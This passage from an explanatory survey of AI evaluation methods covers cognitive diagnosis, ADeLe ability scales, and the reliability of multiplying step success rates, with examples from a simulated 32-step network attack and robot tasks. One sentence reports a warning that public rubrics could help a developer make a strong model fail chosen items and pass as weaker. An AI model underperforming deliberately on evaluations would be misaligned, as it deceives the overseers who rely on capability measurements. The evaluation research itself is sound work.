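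Evaluators can check the data for some of these problems. *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a test for introductory physics courses, reports a slip rate and a guessing rate for every item. It also fits a second model to find items that weak students answer correctly more often than expected.

### Diagnosing 2,765 language models

Researchers have recently started to apply these methods to language models. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses cognitive diagnosis to evaluate models on financial knowledge, with a Q-matrix written by experts. Writing one by hand is difficult for a benchmark with thousands of items. According to *Curriculum Brain*, building the Q-matrix, rather than the statistics, is the barrier to using cognitive diagnosis models widely.

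Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, tried to automate most of it. They used public results on MATH Level 5, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. After removing models and problems with very low scores, they had 2,765 language models and 903 problems. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They converted the text of each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and grouped similar problems into 28 clusters.
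2. They treated each cluster as one sub-skill, which gave a first Q-matrix with one sub-skill per problem. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, summarised what the problems in each cluster required.
3. They fitted a DINA model that could change the Q-matrix where the answers disagreed with it.

Some of the changes to the Q-matrix make sense. For a problem that asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve, the first Q-matrix listed only "range of functions", and the fitted one added "solve equations", which the solution requires. Other changes are harder to believe. For a problem about adding up the numbers in every pair drawn from 1 to 6, the fitted Q-matrix added "game theory with integers". Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that the solution uses a clever shortcut, but it seems more likely that the column had come to represent a different skill from the one in its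 label.

The resulting profiles show differences that a total score would hide. The DeepSeek models in the data had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations, where 1 means certain mastery. Qwen models were more even, mostly between 0.55 and 0.75. All of these models are older, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Two results suggest caution about reading the profiles as lists of sub-skills. Models that supposedly had every sub-skill a problem required still failed it about half the time on average. Some of those failures may reflect real unreliability on hard problems, but they could also occur because the Q-matrix left out much of what the problems require. Ranking the models by average mastery also gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Liu and colleagues take this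 as support for the estimates, but it also means that the models differ mostly in overall ability and that the data contain much less information about particular strengths.

### SkillFocus and randomised links

A Q-matrix can be useful even without a diagnosis model. *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to improve skill packages for agents rather than to diagnose the agents.

Before running any tasks, SkillFocus reads their descriptions and lists recurring requirements, such as writing the exact formula into the specified cells of a spreadsheet. It records which tasks have each requirement in a fixed table. In each round, it scores each requirement by the agent's average result on the training tasks that have it. It then picks the requirement whose tasks have the most unsolved work and revises the instructions using records of the relevant tasks.

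To test whether the table mattered, Wang, Gong and colleagues randomised the links between tasks and requirements. Each task kept the same number of requirements and each requirement the same number of tasks, but the matches were now meaningless. Accuracy on unseen tasks fell by 11.1 to 20.2 percentage points:

| Benchmark | Original links | Randomised links | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 80.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
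| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 77.1% | 59.6% | 17.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (research mathematics) | 43.6% | 23.4% | 20.2 |

The links therefore contained real information about which tasks could benefit from the same advice, but this doesn't show that each requirement is a separate ability of the agent. A plain average can't separate requirements that tend to occur together, so failing a task because of one requirement lowers the agent's score on all the task's other requirements. DINA is designed to address this problem.

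Revisions also raised success on tasks they did not target. After one revision for the spreadsheet tasks, success rose by 46.1 points on tasks with the targeted requirement and by 16.1 points on the rest. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a revision meant to make the agent end every sentence with an emoji did not change success on the three tasks that required this, but raised it by 8.1 points on the other 86. An improvement after a targeted revision is thus weak evidence that the agent had lacked the targeted sub-skill.

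### Few systems, many items

The proofs by Gu and Xu assume independent test takers, but AI systems are few and often closely related. If 30 versions of one model all fail an item because of an oddity in how the base model processes numbers, the item will look as though it requires a rare sub-skill. Even the 2,765 models in the mathematics study belong to a limited number of families, so they provide less evidence than 2,765 independent models would.

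More flexible models don't solve this. *From Scores to Skills* warns that diagnosis models based on neural networks can fit accidental patterns when there are few systems and many sub-skills. Some researchers are developing simpler methods for small groups, as in *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*.

However, an AI system will answer far more items than a pupil can. In a simulation with 30 sub-skills, 500 models and 1,000 items, Liu and colleagues recovered the complete list of sub-skills for 51% of the models. Increasing the number of models to 3,000 raised this only to 61%, while doubling the number of items instead raised it to 92%. The simulated answers followed the DINA model exactly, so gains with real answers would probably be smaller.

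The same thing happens in the small example. If the agent passes three items that require only A and fails three that require only B, the probability of "A only" is 98.7%, even without a joint item. This assumes that slips and lucky guesses are independent across items. Three copies of one item with renamed variables don't meet this assumption, because an agent that gets one right by luck will probably get all three right. The variants should differ in the program, the wording and the kind of code, while requiring the same sub-skill.

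With enough varied items, an evaluator can study one system without comparing it to any others. Suppose an agent passes 54 of 60 items that require only running programs, 15 of 60 that require only reading code and 14 of 60 that require both. These results fit an agent that can run programs, can't read code and passes about a quarter of the items that require reading code by other means. The evaluator could check the one-quarter figure by giving those items to a weak model that clearly can't read code.

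A pass rate of 60% on the code-reading items would be harder to interpret. DINA allows only "has it" or "lacks it". *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) lets someone have a sub-skill to a degree, and a demand level would record how much of it each item requires. But the agent may also have one part of the sub-skill and lack another. If most of its failures involve empty lists, for example, the evaluator should split "reading code" into two columns in the Q-matrix and write new items to test this split.

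## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A Q-matrix records whether an item requires a sub-skill, but many abilities come in degrees. Adding 12 and 7 requires quantitative reasoning, and so does proving a theorem in number theory, but a system that can do the first may be unable to do the second. A *demand level* is a rating of how much of an ability an item requires. If evaluators rate every item this way, they can use a system's results to estimate the level of each of its abilities. Together, these estimates form the system's *ability profile*.

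ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates language-model tasks on a large scale by the abilities they demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. Most of the abilities it covers are very broad, such as logical reasoning. The team chose them in advance, drawing on research into human psychology, animal cognition and AI.

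### Eighteen scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
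| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or online); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Each scale has a *rubric*, a written guide that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example items for each. Level 0 means the item does not require the ability, and level 5 has no upper limit. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

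The last two scales cover difficulty that has little to do with ability. The volume scale, for instance, accounts for an item with ten easy sums being harder to pass than one with a single sum, although the arithmetic is the same. A further rating, *unguessability*, records the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb based on how many people can answer an item. An item is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people has about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. For level 4, the group would need 10,000 people to have the same chance. This means about 3 people in 1,000 can answer a level 3 item, and about 3 in 10,000 can answer a level 4 item. These shares guided the writing of the rubrics and were not measured by giving the items to thousands of people.

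Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to work like lengths, so that level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. But under their rule, only about a hundredth as many people can answer a level 4 item as a level 2 item, so calling it "twice" as demanding is largely a matter of convention.

### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. The items belong to 63 tasks, or groups of similar questions. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of items the model passed at each demand level.

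An item at level 2 for logic may be at level 5 for chemistry, and failing it would then say little about logic. They therefore kept an item for a given scale only if none of its other 17 ratings was higher. They fitted a falling curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%. (In practice, they calculate ability as the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number if the curve starts close to 100%.)

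Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. If *k* were 1, it would pass about 91% of items at level 2, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. Its average score on the 3,785 items used for this curve was 62%. Adding many copies of the level 5 items would push that average below 40% but would not change the success rate at each level or the estimated ability.

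Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile by comparing a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) with an item that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability is 2 and the item requires 4. Its third ability is far higher than the item requires, but this doesn't make up for the shortfall because the example assumes that a system must meet every demand to succeed.

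They call this a causal explanation. An evaluator can test it with a matched item, rewritten to demand only level 1 of the second ability. If the system still fails, the failure must have another cause.

The 15 models differed in their relative strengths as well as in their overall ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, though the last result is based on only about 300 items.

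All of these models are now old. The strongest, a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, already passed many of the level 5 items, so the battery would probably be too easy to measure current models well. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second set of rubrics for items now rated 5 or above.

### Ratings by people and by GPT-4o

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on 18 scales, making 289,944 judgements in total. To check these ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote.

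The preprint measures agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o's lowest score was 0.75, for knowledge of the applied sciences.

By the usual formula for this index, a value of 0.86 on a six-level scale means that two raters still typically differ by about 0.9 of a level. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of items, but errors that the raters share do not. The raters had also helped develop the method, so people who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

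The check is weakest for the hardest items, because the human raters admitted that some were beyond their expertise. GPT-4o may also underrate a problem if it doesn't notice the difficult step. Atypicality is hard to rate because neither a person nor GPT-4o can tell from an item's wording whether another company's model saw it in training.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) discuss the apparent circularity of having a language model rate tests for language models. They argue that the rater only applies a rubric, which contains the judgement of human experts. This is a good answer to the worry that a model sets its own standard, but the rater can still misapply the rubric.

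### Predicting success on new items

Ratings should also help predict whether a model will pass an item it has never attempted. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They did this instead of comparing the model's profile with the item's demands, as the four-ability example did.

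They measured its accuracy with *AUROC*. Take one item that the model passed and one that it failed, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the passed item the better chance. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The preprint compares three predictors, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Information given to the predictor | New items from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
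|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The item's text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| An average of numerical codes for the item's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings did no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. They also took far less compute to use once GPT-4o had produced them. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

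The ADeLe Team's *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* reports how predictable each model is, with figures from 0.775 to 0.882 on familiar tasks and from 0.732 to 0.851 on unseen ones. GPT-4o is the most predictable in both cases.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports roughly 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. AUROC differs from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o passed 71% of the items, so always predicting a pass would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

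In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 19 ratings predicted almost as well as the full set, with AUROC falling by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability also predicted fairly well. A good part of the predictive power therefore comes from features of the items unrelated to reasoning or knowledge.

### What benchmarks demand

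Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to check a benchmark's construct validity. A benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if its items cover too narrow a range of demand levels for the ability it claims to measure, and it lacks *specificity* if they also make substantial demands on other abilities.

The ADeLe Team gave each of 14 benchmarks a validity score. Each score matches the number of abilities the benchmark both claims to measure and does measure, divided by the number it either claims to measure or does measure. The highest was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, scored 17%. Nine of the 14 scored 0%.

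A civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning was among those nine. Its questions also require considerable competence on almost every other scale, so a low score could have many causes. The questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, were mostly easy and varied little in difficulty.

A benchmark that scores 0% can still be useful, because an evaluator who only wants to know whether a system reaches a certain standard may reasonably use items that are all equally difficult. The score also depends on how the team translated each benchmark's stated aim into its own 18 scales. None of these scales covers time, for example, so the team had to use others to judge TimeQA.

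The findings about difficulty are more robust and help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more reasoning. Asking whether a model can reason then means asking at what level of difficulty its reasoning fails.

### The dispute with factor analysis and item response theory

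Psychologists usually work in the opposite direction, from test results to abilities. *Factor analysis* starts with the scores of many test takers on many tests. If scores on some tests tend to rise and fall together, the method attributes the pattern to a shared underlying factor, which the researcher then names.

*Item response theory* estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same set of answers. Its basic curve is much like ADeLe's. The main difference is that ADeLe gets an item's difficulty from a rater rather than from who passed and who failed.

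The ADeLe Team objects that the results of both methods depend on which models and tests an analyst includes. Factor analysis can find an ability only if the models differ in it. If every model can understand a simple sentence, or none can, that ability explains none of the differences between their scores and no factor appears. Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, another study that year found one, and a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI found two.

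In item response theory, a model's ability score can depend on which other models are in the data, because analysts often set zero at the group's average ability. Adding stronger models then lowers the scores of the earlier ones, even though their answers have not changed. The standard version also cannot predict results on an item that no model has attempted, because it has no estimate of that item's difficulty.

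Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy. Testing agencies keep scores comparable from year to year by reusing some items and holding their difficulties fixed, and AI evaluators can do the same. A 1973 variant, the *linear logistic test model*, calculates an item's difficulty from a list of its demands, so it can predict results on new items, but it assigns each test taker only one ability. The number of factors varies, but one general ability and several narrower ones can exist together, and some statistical models include both.

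The older methods also have an advantage over ADeLe, because they estimate difficulty from how systems actually perform. Suppose GPT-4o rates an item at level 2, but nearly every model fails it for a reason the rubrics don't cover. Item response theory would classify the item as difficult, whereas ADeLe would count the failures as evidence of low ability. Factor analysis can show that two abilities with different names always rise and fall together in the systems tested. Item response theory can also save a lot of testing, since researchers have used it to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of it.

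ADeLe's results also depend on the choice of tests. When selecting items for one scale, it removes those rated higher on another scale but keeps those rated equally high. Suppose 80% of the items kept for logic at level 4 also demand level 4 abstraction. A system with excellent logic and very poor abstraction would fail most of them and appear weak at logic. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their estimates depend on how the scales correlate in their set of items.

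Two pairs of scales correlated above 0.8, and both involved learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues argue that such scales are still distinct if somebody can write an item that is high on one and low on the other. This is true, but an evaluator has to include enough of those items for the profile to separate the two abilities.

ADeLe is better than item response theory for tracking progress over time, because adding a new model leaves the profiles of earlier models unchanged. Evaluators can use item response theory alongside it to find items whose ADeLe ratings don't match their observed difficulty, so that people can recheck them.

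### Other lists of abilities

Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe's method to help employers choose tasks for AI systems. Their August 2026 study began with 18 capabilities of its own and kept eight dimensions. The original list covered memory, executive control (managing one's own thinking and actions), understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative abilities. It included working memory, which Zhou and colleagues had left out because they thought it wasn't very informative about AI systems. The two studies share some authors, so this difference probably comes more from their purposes than from competing theories of the mind.

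Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work. They found that the systems' results varied more between capabilities than between model families, and that different kinds of work drew on a similar core of capabilities.

An ability's importance to a task is different from the level of that ability the task demands. An accountant may say quantitative reasoning matters a great deal without saying how difficult the calculations are. Prunty and colleagues therefore present their suitability scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial, since the scores don't show whether a system meets a required level.

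A weighted score can also hide a critical weakness. If two capabilities are weighted equally, a system with levels 2 and 4 scores the same as one with levels 3 and 3, but only the second can be expected to handle a job that needs level 3 of both.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published another list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*. The ADeLe Team considers it better grounded than an earlier attempt to define artificial general intelligence by percentages on a list of human abilities, but objects that it has no general scales. Without a demand level for each item, an evaluator can't compare a system's profile with a new item to predict the result.

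That criticism comes from a rival team, and writing rubrics for Google DeepMind's list would easily fix the problem. The ADeLe Team itself says the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers build predictive models and use them to select the most relevant abilities. But if models built from different lists predict about equally well, their success is weak evidence that any one list describes the real components of a system's ability.

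### Too broad for a specific danger

ADeLe's scales are much broader than the sub-skills that matter for a particular threat. The scale for knowledge of the natural sciences covers astronomy, ecology and virology. Two models could both have a level of 4.3 on it, one because it is good at astronomy and the other because it is good at virology, and only the second would worry an evaluator of biological risks. Mathematics and computer science share a scale, and no scale covers finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in software.

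The battery also leaves out tasks that need long answers or have several valid answers, because a language model could not grade them reliably. This excludes most of the work in planning an experiment or repairing a program. The battery contains only text questions, so it doesn't test how an agent uses tools or recovers from its own mistakes.

The 50% standard may be wrong for safety purposes too. Under it, a system that succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts would have an ability below the level the task demands, yet it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An evaluator concerned with repeatable attacks should look for the level at which success becomes very rare, which requires far more items at high difficulty.

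Public rubrics could also help a dishonest developer. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could use them to decide which items a strong model should fail, so that its profile convincingly resembles a weaker model's.

The method still works with narrower scales. For biological risk, experts could write a rubric for diagnosing failed laboratory procedures, from an obvious omission at level 1 to a fault that only a few specialists would recognise at level 5. They would need enough items at every level, and they would have to verify that a model can apply the rubric as they do. The broad scales would still be useful as a check. If a system fails the level 3 items only when the description of the procedure is very long, it probably has trouble with reading rather than diagnosis.

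## Whether passing the parts predicts passing the whole

An obvious way to estimate how often a system will pass a whole task is to multiply its pass rates on the parts. This estimate is sometimes very accurate, but it can also be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

### The product rule

Suppose an agent must pass every step of a task (an AND gate), and passing one step doesn't change its chance of passing another. Then:

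P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose that, in the Checkmk repair, the agent writes a working test in 90% of attempts, finds the faulty code in 80%, edits it correctly in 90% and checks the result properly in 95%. Its chance of completing the repair would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62%.

Steps are rarely independent, but there is a version of the rule that doesn't need them to be:

P(whole) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

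P(2 | 1) is the chance of passing step 2 among runs that passed step 1. This version always holds if the task requires every step in order, but its terms are hard to measure.

Suppose an agent finds the faulty code for 80 of 100 faults and repairs 60 of those 80. It repairs 75% of the faults it finds, and 0.8 × 0.75 gives the correct overall success rate, 60%. Now suppose the evaluator tests repair separately by showing the agent the faulty code in all 100 cases, and it repairs 65. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.65 gives 52%, which is too low. The 20 faults the agent couldn't find were also harder to repair, so they lowered its separate repair score even though the agent never gets to repair them in a real run.

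*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which something settled at the start of a run, such as whether the agent has understood the project, determines whether all later attempts succeed or all fail. If this goes well in 30% of runs, each of two steps tested separately will have a 30% success rate. Multiplying the two rates as if the steps were independent predicts that both will succeed in 9% of runs, but the true figure is 30%.

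### Why gradual gains can look sudden

If all the steps have the same success rate, a modest gain per step makes a large difference to a long task:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 19.4% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 72.5% |

An evaluator who runs only the 32-step task, ten times per model, would probably see no successes until the per-step success rate passed 90%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as one reason some capabilities of language models appear to emerge abruptly.

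Multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicts success on the whole task best when the steps are alike and each starts from a known state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The correct move at every point is known in advance, so the researchers could test a random sample of steps, each from the correct starting position. The error rate per step stayed stable as they added disks, and they used such estimates to set up the system before the full run. A system needs an error rate of at most about seven per ten million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error.

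Few real tasks are like the puzzle, where the thousandth move is the same kind of problem as the first. The last step of a software repair, for example, may depend on a guess the agent made an hour earlier.

### How much retries help

An agent that fails a step can often try again. If its tries are independent, each has a chance p of passing, and the agent can tell when one has failed, its chance of passing within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 50% chance becomes 94% with four tries. For a task that requires ten such steps, the chance of completing it rises from 0.1% to 52%.

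Most of this gain depends on the agent noticing its failures. If it notices only half of them and moves on after the rest, allowing four tries raises its chance of passing a step from 50% to just 66%, and its chance of passing ten steps in a row is less than 2%. The ability to check its own work can therefore matter more than its skill at any one step.

The effect of retries also depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare agents that keep every completed step with agents that return to the start after a failure. Suppose both have a 10% chance of passing each step of a four-step task, and a budget of 20 tries at individual steps. The agent that keeps its progress finishes the task about 13% of the time, while the one that starts again finishes about 0.15% of the time.

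The same distinction applies to repeating a whole task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses two measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 76% and its pass^4 is under 1%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught, but a company that wants to rely on the agent needs a high pass^k.

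### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Later in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported further runs, including some with a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column gives the per-step success rate that would produce each result if all 32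 steps were equally hard and independent.

| Model | Complete runs | Implied rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true completion rate of about 7% to 65% (a standard 95% interval), which implies a success rate per step of 92% to 99%. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ by less than the table suggests.

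The steps also differ in difficulty. If each of the 32 steps had a 96.3% chance of success, an average run would complete about 18 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 each, compared with the 12 expected if the steps were equally hard. This suggests the harder steps come later in the attack.

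A model can also get stuck at a particular step. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that this result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. An evaluator could test this by starting GLM-5.2 from a prepared state just after step 11. If it still failed, it would probably lack the skill, whereas a pass would make the long run up to that point the more likely cause.

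The steps are also not independent. Every step draws on the same budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit. A run that wastes tokens on step 5 has fewer left for step 25. An early discovery, such as an administrator's password, might also make several later steps easier. For both reasons, 96.3% is a summary of three successes in ten, not a measure of the model's reliability on any one step.

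AISI also tests cyber skills in isolation, but multiplying those scores gives a poor estimate of success on the whole attack. The first version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. If it had a 73% chance of passing each of the 32 steps, it would finish the attack about once in 24,000 runs. It finished three times in ten, presumably because most steps are easier than an expert task and because it could retry within a run.

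By May, the isolated tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest isolated tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. Each task would take an expert eight to twelve hours. But GPT-5.5 failed the 32-step attack in seven of ten runs. The newer Mythos Preview failed it in four, and failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in seven.

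GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on isolated tasks. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the isolated tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack. AISI treats the attack comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few simulated networks to test on.

The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Against a defended network, a failed step might end the attack instead of just using a few more tokens, so the completion rates don't apply to real companies with good security.

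### Estimating rare success from milestones

If a system succeeds once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 1,000 runs to see a single success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper *milestone method* in 2024:

1. Divide the task into milestones that an agent must reach in order.
2. For each milestone, start the agent as though it had already reached all the earlier ones, and record how often it reaches the next.
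3. Multiply the rates.

If a task has five milestones, each with a 25% success rate, the whole-task success rate is about 0.1%. With 500 full runs, the evaluator would often see no successes, and the typical error in the estimate would be larger than the true value. With 100 runs at each milestone instead, the typical error would be about 40% of the true value.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten small tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone, starting the later milestones from states the model had reached itself. They scored the full runs in two ways. The strict rule required the correct answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. The lenient rule required only the correct final answer.

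| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, nine of the ten observed rates fell within the interval around the milestone estimate. Multiplication therefore works when the task requires the milestones. Under the lenient rule, seven of the ten rates were above the interval. An agent can get the right final answer after giving a wrong intermediate one, or without using the expected route, and the milestones leave out these other ways to succeed.

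For a dangerous capability, the lenient rule is usually the relevant one, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker followed the evaluator's plan. On the program-modifying task, the estimated success rate was one in 1,000, but the model succeeded three times in 100. Three successes are too few to establish a rate, but they are a small warning that the method may underestimate the chance of rare successes, which it is meant to estimate.

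Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps have a natural order, which favours the method. They expect larger errors on complex work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly start in several places.

Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks on which the model never reaches a milestone unaided. The model writes several possible next moves, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i* on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i(i + 1)). Picking the first option therefore halves the estimate, even when every option on the list is good.

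On the doubling task, which has eight milestones, the method estimated a 0.4% success rate, but the model succeeded 96% of the time. Halving 100% eight times gives 0.4%, so the estimate could hardly have been higher, however capable the model was. Højmark and colleagues add that an evaluator could halve any estimate by asking the agent to print "hello world" at the end. They found that the method underestimated success on all ten tasks, and they consider it unreliable for safety decisions.

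These errors come from the calculations, so better models won't remove them. Højmark and colleagues recommend using rare-event techniques from physics and engineering that don't require a fixed list of milestones.

### Robot skills that fail when chained

The milestone estimates above were too low because agents had other routes to completing the task. Estimates can also be too high when a system passes each step from a clean starting state but fails from the state its own earlier steps produce.

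Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, studied this with a simulated household robot. They first tested its skills one at a time, starting each trial from a snapshot of a successful human demonstration. The robot picked things up in 28 of 29 trials, put them in containers in 11 of 13, opened doors in 7 of 7 and moved to a target in 27 of 35. In total, it passed 90 of 104 trials, or 87%.

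They then had an AI agent call the same skills in sequence to do ten household tasks, such as making popcorn or putting shoes on a rack. The only task the robot completed was turning on a radio.

One success in ten is weaker evidence of a collapse than it seems, because the robot did about as badly as a chain of independent steps would. The tasks took between 4 and 26 steps, and at 87% success per step, the product rule predicts only about two successes in ten.

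The partial results are more informative. If each step independently succeeded 87% of the time, the robot would complete about 45% of the average plan before its first failure. Over 30 runs, it completed only 19.5%, even though it was allowed to retry. In one round of ten runs, 100 of 232 skill attempts (43%) succeeded. Repeated attempts at the same hard step lower that figure, but they probably don't explain the whole drop from 87%.

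Many failures began at the *handover*, where one skill ends and the next begins. The robot might stop with a can in view but out of reach, which counts as having moved to the can but makes it impossible to pick up. Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object but failed to grasp, press or place it | 58 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot had found the wrong object | 37 |
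| The robot stopped short of a position from which the next skill could start | 35 |

Rui and colleagues also compared two rules for when the agent could stop moving. Under the looser rule, the robot only had to reach the right area, and the agent solved none of the ten tasks. Under the stricter rule, the target had to be within arm's reach. The agent made 25 more attempts to move into position and solved one task, turning on the radio. One extra success could be luck, but the stricter rule plausibly caused it, because the switch worked only after the robot had moved closer.

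The study's samples are small, and its two halves use different standards of success. A vision-language model judged the single skills, with human review, while the simulator judged whole tasks. The same kind of automatic judge decided when the robot could go on to the next skill. Two people confirmed 20 of 21 failures the judge reported, but the published check doesn't cover the passes it awarded. Some of those passes are suspicious, because in the task of bringing in wood, the judge passed 15 of 16 attempts and the task still failed.

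### Solving the steps of a maths problem

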